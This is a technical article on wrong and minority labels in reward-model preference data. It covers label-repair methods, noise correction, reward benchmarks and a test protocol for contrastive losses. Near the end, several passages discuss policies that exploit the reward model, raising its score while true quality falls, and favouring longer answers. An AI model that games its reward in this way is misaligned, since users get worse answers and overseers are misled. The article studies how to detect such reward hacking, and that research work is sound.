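Wang and colleagues at Fudan looked for bad labels without hiring new labellers. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged this gap over the ten models, calling the result the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of Anthropic's training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label.

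| Prompt | Preference strength | Standard deviation across models | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | Wrong label |
| Setting up an outdoor running routine (both responses ask a clarifying question) | 0.0027 | 0.22 | Ambiguous |
| A singer's home address (the chosen response refuses) | 9.16 | 0.99 | Clear preference |

To check the measure, they sorted held-out pairs by strength, split them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of pairs in the weakest group, 54.4% in the group near zero and 95.6% in the strongest. They also trained a separate model on each tenth of the training data, ranked by strength. The two weakest tenths produced models worse than guessing, and the next two produced models about as good as guessing. Training on the strongest tenth alone did not produce the best model.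 The training loss fell quickly to zero, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns.

They tried three repairs. Label flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses in pairs that look wrong, and it turned the weakest groups into useful training data. Soft labels replace the ranking loss with

−(1 − α) log σ(gap) − α log σ(−gap)

This loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − α)/α), or 2.2 when α is 0.1, so widening the gap further does not reduce it. Soft labels helped most on the strongest pairs, where an ordinary model overfits.

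An adaptive margin trains the reward model to put a wider gap between the rewards of two responses when the preference between them is stronger. The formula in the report subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it is a constant and has no effect on training. The loss Meta used for Llama 2, −log σ(gap − m), has the margin m inside the logarithm and fits the description. At a gap of 1, the gradient's magnitude is 0.27 with no margin and 0.73 with a margin of 2. A suspected wrong label gets a negative margin, which weakens the push towards that label.

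The margin mainly affects pairs that are already easy to tell apart, although the report presents it as a way to distinguish similar responses. A close pair has a strength near zero, so its margin is also near zero and its training hardly changes. In the group between the weakest 30% and 40%, where the responses barely differ, the margin improved accuracy slightly and soft labels had almost no effect. None of the three repairs clearly helps with close pairs.

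In reinforcement learning without the usual penalty, policies moved steadily away from the starting model when the reward model's labels had been repaired by flipping or softening, while policies trained against the ordinary and margin-only reward models moved away sharply late in training. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with repaired labels clearly better on harmlessness but only a little better on helpfulness.

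### Wrong labels or minority preferences

Voting among reward models may discard preferences that are rare but real. The ten models were trained on the same labels and differ only in the order of the data, so all ten are weak on any preference the labels underrepresent. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the order, but it is little evidence of whether the label is right.

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a detailed answer and 30% prefer a concise one, all honestly. A reward model that learns this split correctly scores the detailed answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The 30% of pairs where the concise answer won then have negative strength, so the repairs treat them as errors.

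| Treatment of the 30% | Effective preference for detail | Score gap that training aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 70% | 0.85 |
| Soften, α = 0.1 | 73% | 0.99 |
| Soften, α = 0.5 | 85% | 1.73 |
| Drop or flip | 100% | No limit |

Flipping therefore turns a divided opinion into a unanimous one, while mild softening keeps most of the disagreement.

The Fudan results partly support this objection. On the original validation labels, the ordinary and margin-only models beat the models trained on flipped or softened labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the noise. But purely random errors in the training labels can't help a model predict errors in held-out labels, so if the ordinary model does better there, the labels that the repairs changed must contain some regular pattern, which could be a shared bias or a genuine preference.

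GPT-4's verdicts suggest the opposite for the most extreme pairs, where it rejected more than 80% of the labels. However, the weakest 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set, and GPT-4 may prefer the same responses as the majority.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tests flipping more directly, by asking people whether they agree with the flipped labels. When a single baseline reward model selected the labels to flip, people agreed with only 57% of the flips. The other 43% replaced labels that people thought were right. When two reward models selected them together, agreement rose to 92%, so the quality of the flips depends heavily on the models used. Even 92% agreement doesn't settle the question of minority preferences, because the people checking the flips may hold the majority view.

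Two other papers treat a model's disagreement with a label in opposite ways, and the disagreement alone can't show which treatment is right. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for minority groups and keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the group's label, on the grounds that these show what is distinctive about the group. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on image generators, counts wrong labels as minority preferences and favours whichever label better matches the general public's view.

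This follows from the noise formula. The same data, with 70% of labels favouring the detailed answer, could come from people who split 70–30 and label without error, or from people who all prefer the detailed answer but mislabel 30% of the time.

### Correcting for noise with a few trusted labels

Information from outside the noisy labels can break that tie. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each example's label is to be wrong, and then correct the loss. If the label "good" is wrongly recorded as "bad" with probability μ, and the reverse happens with probability ν, the corrected loss for an example marked good is

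[ (1 − ν) × loss if good − μ × loss if bad ] / (1 − μ − ν)

If good and bad responses are each mislabeled 25% of the time, the corrected loss for a response labeled "good" is 1.5 times the loss for "good" minus 0.5 times the loss for "bad". Averaged over the possible labeling errors, this equals the loss that the true label would have given. The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information, so training still needs many labels.

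They set aside 5% of each dataset as trusted labels and corrupted the rest, with error rates that varied from example to example. The table gives R² on clean test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all examples | Separate rate for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
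| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

Estimating a rate for each example gave most of the gain. The best competing method, which also used the trusted labels, reached 0.291, 0.470 and 0.771. The proposed method's value for pairwise reward models is unproven, because it handles ratings of single responses rather than comparisons and the label errors are artificial. The network also came from an existing reward model, whose features already reflected human preferences.

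An earlier method from the same group, described in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), needs no trusted labels. It drops examples whose labels conflict with those of similar texts. On HelpSteer, with a different noise set-up, R² rose from 0.087 to 0.308. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when the errors follow a systematic pattern. The method could also discard close pairs, since a correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit are nearly identical texts with opposite labels.

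The same paper estimates that 39% of the samples in Anthropic's dataset may be mislabelled, but this probably overstates the share of wrong preferences. It counts 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons, so it apparently judged each response separately. A poor response can still be correctly labelled as chosen if the rejected one is worse.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that ordinary direct preference optimisation beat the noise-robust versions when the labels were clean.

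### Which remedy to try first

Developers should first estimate the label error rate by having two new people label a few hundred random pairs. If errors are random, the rate is roughly (1 − √(2a − 1))/2, where a is the fraction of pairs on which the two people agree. The same people should also label about a hundred of the pairs with the lowest preference strength. If they reject the original label nine times in ten, most of those labels are probably mistakes. If they split 70–30, the labels probably reflect a real difference of opinion, and developers should leave them alone or soften them slightly.

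When labels are reliable but few, the text-generation loss is the best-supported extra loss for language models, and a linear head on a frozen network is a useful baseline that takes little compute to train. The published SimCSE and SwAV comparisons used the full training sets, so they are not direct evidence that those losses help when labels are scarce.

If the errors look random, mild soft labels on all pairs are the simplest remedy, since they need no ensemble and reverse no preferences. Money for more labels is better spent on new pairs than on relabelling old ones. With a 25% error rate, the majority vote of three labellers is still wrong 16% of the time, and by the arithmetic above, three labels on one pair are only about as useful as two labels on separate pairs.

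If label errors tend to favour one kind of answer, such as longer ones, more labels of the same kind won't fix them, and neither will an unlabelled loss. Developers then need trusted labels or pairs altered to separate length from quality. They should flip labels only as a last resort, after people have checked a sample of the proposed flips, because the 57% and 92% agreement rates in *Skywork-Reward-V2* show how much the result depends on the models that select the flips.

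## Testing whether a reward model ranks close pairs better

The published SimCSE and SwAV comparisons do not show whether those losses improve the ranking of close pairs, because each setting had a single run, batch sizes differed and nobody scored close pairs separately. A better test of any of these remedies trains control versions of the reward model alongside the new one, compares them all on pairs grouped by closeness, and then checks whether the best one also produces better policies.

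### Four versions to train

The test needs four versions, or arms, which start from the same language model and learn from the same labelled pairs.

| Arm | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ranking loss only | Starting point |
| Dropout | Ranking loss on the same dropout copies, no contrastive loss | Its lead over the baseline is the effect of the copies |
| Full | Dropout copies and the contrastive loss | Its lead over the dropout arm is the effect of the contrastive loss |
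| Shuffled | As the full arm, but with the wrong partners in the positive pairs | Its gap to the full arm is the effect of correct pairing |

For SimCSE, the shuffled arm pairs the first view of each response with the second view of a random response to another prompt. The weight, temperature and amount of computation stay the same. The negatives should exclude a response's own second view, or the loss will push the response away from itself. For SwAV, the model uses each response to predict the cluster of a random other response.

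The full arm has to beat both the dropout arm and the shuffled arm. Suppose the baseline scores 70.0%, the dropout arm 70.6%, the full arm 71.0% and the shuffled arm 69.2%. The full arm leads the baseline by 1.0 point, but the dropout copies account for 0.6 of that. Its lead over the shuffled arm is 1.8 points, mostly because pulling unrelated responses together hurt the shuffled arm.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, used a similar control for a change to policy training. Their method skips responses whose scores look unreliable, so they also trained a policy that skipped the same number at random. The win rate was 57.3% with nothing skipped, 54.3% with random skipping and 62.5% with their method. Random skipping did not raise the win rate, so training on fewer responses does not explain the improvement.

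All four arms need the same number of labelled pairs per update, the same number of updates and the same number of tuning runs. If ten settings are equally good and their scores differ only by run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the ten will score about 0.8 points above their average. A method with ten tries will therefore appear to beat a baseline with one. The baseline has no contrastive weight to tune, but developers can use its tries to tune the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. In *RewardBench 2*, eight of the 18 best newly trained models had made two passes instead of one, so the number of passes matters more than common practice suggests.

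After choosing settings on tuning data, developers should retrain every arm with new random seeds and score it on test data that shares no prompts with the tuning data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about 15.7 × s² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs in points. That is four runs if s is 0.5 and eight if s is 0.68, the rough upper estimate from the published SwAV results.

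### Choosing the test pairs

The measure of closeness needs to come from something other than the models under test. Calling a pair close when the baseline gives its two responses nearly the same score favours every other model. Suppose two reward models each estimate the true difference in quality with independent noise, and that the differences and the noise are normally distributed around zero with the same variance. Each model then ranks 75% of all pairs correctly. On pairs whose two responses get almost equal scores from the first model, that model ranks 50% correctly and the second ranks about 70% correctly, even though the two models are equally good.

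Similarity in wording is easy to measure without a reward model, for instance by counting shared words or edits. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap from 0 to 1, of 0.39 to 0.41 between paired responses. It also retests reward models on paraphrased responses to check that they were not relying on stock phrases. Two calculations that differ in one digit overlap by far more than 0.4, so a test of close pairs also needs pairs that score near 1.

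People have to judge which pairs are close in quality. Developers can have five people label each pair, then group the pairs by whether the labels split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. Different people should supply the labels used to score the reward model's accuracy. If opinion on a pair is evenly divided, five labellers will still all agree one time in 16, and scoring against the same five labels would treat that chance agreement as a clear preference.

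The two measures together sort pairs by similarity of wording and difference in quality. A contrastive loss is most likely to help on pairs with nearly identical wording and a clear difference in quality, because the two responses have nearly the same representation but the label is reliable. On pairs with different wording and nearly equal quality, accuracy is limited mostly by unreliable labels, so no loss can raise it much.

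The test set also needs real ties. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 has 102 prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. If a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5, it meets the first condition but fails the second, because the two right answers are 2.0 apart and "green" is only 0.5 above "brown". Good ranking elsewhere does not guarantee a good score on Ties. The 4-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 96.6% on the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, but 67.4% on Ties.

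Some evaluations leave this part out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it, leaving 1,763 prompts, because its judges pick one best response out of four. Such a test would not show whether a contrastive loss pushes equally good answers apart.

Finally, the set should include pairs of responses that differ only in style and so should get the same score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that runs paired probes for bias towards length, formatting, confidence, flattery and repetition. It reports each bias as Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The software includes too few probes for statistical analysis, and Nadaf recommends that users write their own.

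### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known public test of whether reward models detect subtle differences between responses. One example has two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ in a single word, "superposition" (right) or "entanglement" (wrong). A public reward model gave the right explanation 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

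The benchmark has 1,327 items.

| Part | Items | How the rejected response differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o inserted a factual error, which people then checked |
| Safety | 441 | It refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one |
| Maths | 529 | GPT-4o got the answer wrong in another attempt |
| Code | 228 | GPT-4o's program failed its tests in another attempt |

(The paper's text gives 183 chat items, but its table of sizes gives 129.)

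Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per item. "Normal" accuracy covers the three where the styles match, "easy" accuracy the three where the right response has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy the three where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the 2024 tests, scored 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard comparisons.

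Hard accuracy mainly measures resistance to style, so normal accuracy is a better measure of how well a reward model ranks close pairs. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with the text-generation loss show the difference.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, a conventional Llama 3 8B reward model | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
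| Llama 3 8B with a text-generation (SFT) loss | 83.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 68.2 |

The hard score is 5.3 points higher, the normal score 1.4 points higher and the easy score 3.0 points lower. Different teams trained the two models, but this pattern is much more consistent with the model relying less on style than with it detecting finer differences in content.

Safety items should not count as close pairs either, because a refusal and a harmful answer look very different. Skywork scored 95.7% on Safety but 54.5% on Code. Excluding Safety leaves 886 items in the other three parts.

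RM-Bench can also supply pairs that differ only in style. GPT-4o removed the Markdown from the detailed responses and kept the content, so a correct detailed response should get the same score with or without Markdown. The short versions are summaries that leave things out, so a lower score for them might be justified.

### Why RewardBench no longer separates models

The top scores on *RewardBench* (2024) are now close together, although the paper presented its wide range of scores as an advantage for telling similar models apart. Of the ten conventional reward models that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, seven score between 93.1% and 95.1%. The best score leaves roughly 150 errors on 2,985 pairs, some of which may come from disputable labels. Liu and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind often take the better response from a strong language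 model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style.

*RewardBench 2* replaces the pairs with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Its prompts are mostly new and were checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Leading models on the old benchmark score 20 or more points lower on the new one. The hardest part tests precise instruction following, such as answering without the letter u, and the model with the best overall average scored 66.3% on it.

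A benchmark is also more useful if its scores predict how good the resulting policies are. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, from two starting models and five dataset sizes between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs, and used each to train a policy. Across the ten, the policy's win rate correlated at 0.34 with RewardBench score and 0.78 with RM-Bench score. Liu and colleagues had found 0.21 and 0.55 with four reward models. The correlation was higher for RM-Bench in both studies, but the samples were small. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.78, and from about −0.4 to 0.8 for 0.34. The ten models also differed greatly in training data, so the correlation shows that RM-Bench detects large differences between reward models. Two reward models that differ only by one extra loss are much harder to separate.

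Huo and colleagues' own benchmark, MRMBench, had a correlation of 0.89. It freezes the network and trains a small classifier on the representations to predict ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, without using the reward model's scores. This is a useful way to evaluate an auxiliary loss, and sounder than a t-SNE plot, because it tests whether the representations contain information about these qualities. But a contrastive loss could raise the classifier's accuracy without the reward head using the added information, so the benchmark cannot replace a ranking test.

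### Current scores, and models that reason first

Recent papers usually test on several benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, RMB (a large set built around everyday uses), JudgeBench (hard questions with objectively right answers) and PPE. PPE comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which compares its measures with people's ratings of the trained policies.

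The table gives accuracy in per cent. All figures except RightDiff's come from Wu and colleagues. "Reasoning" models write an analysis before choosing a response.

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Single score | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Single score | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | – |
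| BR-RM, 14B | Reasoning | 92.1 | 85.9 | – |
| RightDiff, 8B | Reasoning | 86.1 | 76.1 | – |
| Fast-Slow, 8B, immediate answer | One-word choice | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B, with reasoning | Reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

The last two rows show the same network with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its RM-Bench accuracy by 7.9 points, so developers who mainly want a judge for close pairs have reason to include a reasoning model in the test. Reasoning adds hundreds of words per comparison, but the Fast-Slow model can also reason only when its immediate answer is uncertain, which uses 22.5% fewer tokens and scores 87.9% on RM-Bench. It compares two responses instead of scoring each one, so it can't be used directly in ordinary policy training.

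*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the aim of this test. It trains a model to list the differences between two responses, mark each as material or immaterial, and judge only on the material ones. In reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward only if its verdict is right, and the reward is larger the better its listed differences match a reference list. The model scores 82.6% on RewardBench's Chat-Hard. On RM-Bench it scores 73.1% on chat, 75.9% on maths and 63.2% on code, where it still picks the faulty program more than a third of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues claim that it beats all open reward models, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2 and other models with higher RM-Bench scores.

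### How many pairs the test needs

Rearranging the paired standard error gives the number of test pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / gain²

where d is the share of pairs on which the two models disagree. If d is 10% and the gain is one point, n is 7.84 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or 7,840 pairs. Turned round, the formula gives the smallest gain that each benchmark can detect when d is 10%.

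| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 129 | 7.8 points |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 456 | 4.1 points |
| JudgeBench | 620 | 3.6 points |
| RM-Bench, all | 1,327 | 2.4 points |
| RewardBench, all | 2,985 | 1.6 points |
| RMB | 25,845 | 0.6 points |

Of these public sets, only RMB is large enough to detect a one-point gain. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) gives RMB's size, and the RMB row assumes every item is an independent comparison.

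RM-Bench's nine comparisons per item give less information than nine independent ones would, because a model that misses an error in one style will often miss it in the others. If results for any two comparisons from the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the nine give as much information as 1.8 independent comparisons, and using all nine instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from 2.4 points to 1.8. Developers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole items.

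Testing only close pairs takes far fewer labels. Suppose close pairs make up a fifth of the data, the arms disagree on 30% of them and 5% of the rest, and the only benefit is a five-point gain on close pairs. Over the full set, the arms disagree on 10% of pairs and the gain is one point, so the test needs 7,840 pairs. On close pairs alone, it needs 7.84 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 940.

These figures account only for the choice of test pairs, and variation between training runs adds more noise. With 7,840 pairs and four runs per arm, each with a noise of 0.5 points, the smallest detectable gain rises from 1.0 to about 1.4 points. Doubling both the pairs and the runs brings it back to 1.0. Before looking at any results, developers should choose the comparison that will decide the question, such as the full arm against the dropout arm on the closest group. Otherwise, if they test 20 groups and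 there is no real effect, one would be expected to show a "significant" difference by chance.

### Selecting the best of n responses

Best-of-n selection tests the reward model on the policy's own responses without training a policy. All four arms select from the same stored responses, perhaps 16 per prompt, and the selected responses are then checked with an answer key, program tests or human judges.

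The results are easier to interpret when compared with the average quality of a random pick and the quality of the best answer available. If a random pick is right 50% of the time and a right answer is available 80% of the time, an arm whose picks are right 65% of the time has achieved half of the possible improvement.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts well how it will perform when choosing among sampled answers. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt from the policy Tulu 3 8B, on seven evaluations including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Performance on these evaluations correlated at 0.87 with the average RewardBench 2 score. The Ties part of the benchmark was a weaker predictor, because none of the seven evaluations measures whether a model treats equally good answers alike.

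Developers should repeat the selection with 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers. The score of the chosen answer always rises with the number of answers, but its true quality may not. Suppose one arm's picks are right 60% of the time with 4 answers, 64% with 16 and 59% with 256. Beyond some point, adding answers mostly makes the arm more likely to pick one that it overrates. An arm whose accuracy peaks later, or does not fall, is safer to use for training a policy.

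### Training a policy

In the last test, developers train a policy against each arm's reward model, using at least two or three seeds per arm. All the policies need the same starting model, prompts and number of steps. Developers should first rescale every arm's scores to the same standard deviation, so that larger score gaps don't weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A better reward model may not produce a visibly better policy. *RewardBench 2* trained policies with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a policy trained with direct preference optimisation averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies close to 60.3. An improvement of one or two points in reward model accuracy could easily fail to show up in policy scores, so equally good policies do not show that the arms rank close pairs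 equally well.

In the same experiments, the reward model's starting point had a larger effect. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of training, such as a Llama Instruct reward model and a Tulu policy, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. All four arms should therefore start from the policy's model family.

Measuring win rates between policies also takes many prompts. By the same arithmetic used earlier for labels, detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 784 prompts, and a test on 100 prompts can reliably detect only a win rate of about 64% or higher.

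Length is the most likely cause of a false win. Telling the judge to ignore it may not work, so developers should estimate what the win rate would be at equal length by fitting

log-odds of a win = a + b × log(length of new answer / length of old answer)

The value of a gives the advantage when both answers are equally long. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons with answers 15% longer, and b is 2. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, and length accounts for 0.28 of that. The remaining 0.13 corresponds to a win rate of 53%, so most of the policy's lead came from its longer answers.

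To catch overoptimisation, developers should plot the reward model's score throughout training beside a quality measure not used in training, such as answer keys or human ratings. Comparing the arms' policies at equal distances from the starting model is fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of steps, because some policies move faster.

The choice of final checkpoint also matters. Huo and colleagues saved the policy every 200 steps to limit this problem, and kept the version with the best reward score on validation prompts. If that score comes from the reward model used in training, this rule may select the policy that exploits the model most, so an outside judge should choose the checkpoint.

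### Reading the results

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Full arm beats the baseline but not the dropout arm | The dropout copies produced the gain |
| Full arm beats the dropout arm but not the shuffled arm | The extra loss works as general regularisation, and the choice of positive pairs doesn't matter |
| Full arm beats both on the whole test set but not on close pairs | The model ranks better, but not where responses are similar |
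| Full arm beats both on close pairs, and scores for ties and style-only pairs stay close | The contrastive loss helps the model rank similar responses |
| Accuracy on close pairs rises, but ties also move apart | The model separates similar responses whether or not one is better |
| RM-Bench hard accuracy rises and normal accuracy doesn't | The model relies less on style, without seeing finer differences in content |
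| Score gaps or classifier accuracy rise and ranking doesn't | The scale or the representation changed, and the reward head gained nothing useful |
| Ranking improves but best-of-n selection doesn't | The test pairs probably don't resemble the policy's own mistakes, or the selection test was too small |
| The policy wins more often, but not at equal length | The reward model favours longer answers |
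| The score rises while true quality falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model, whatever its benchmark accuracy |
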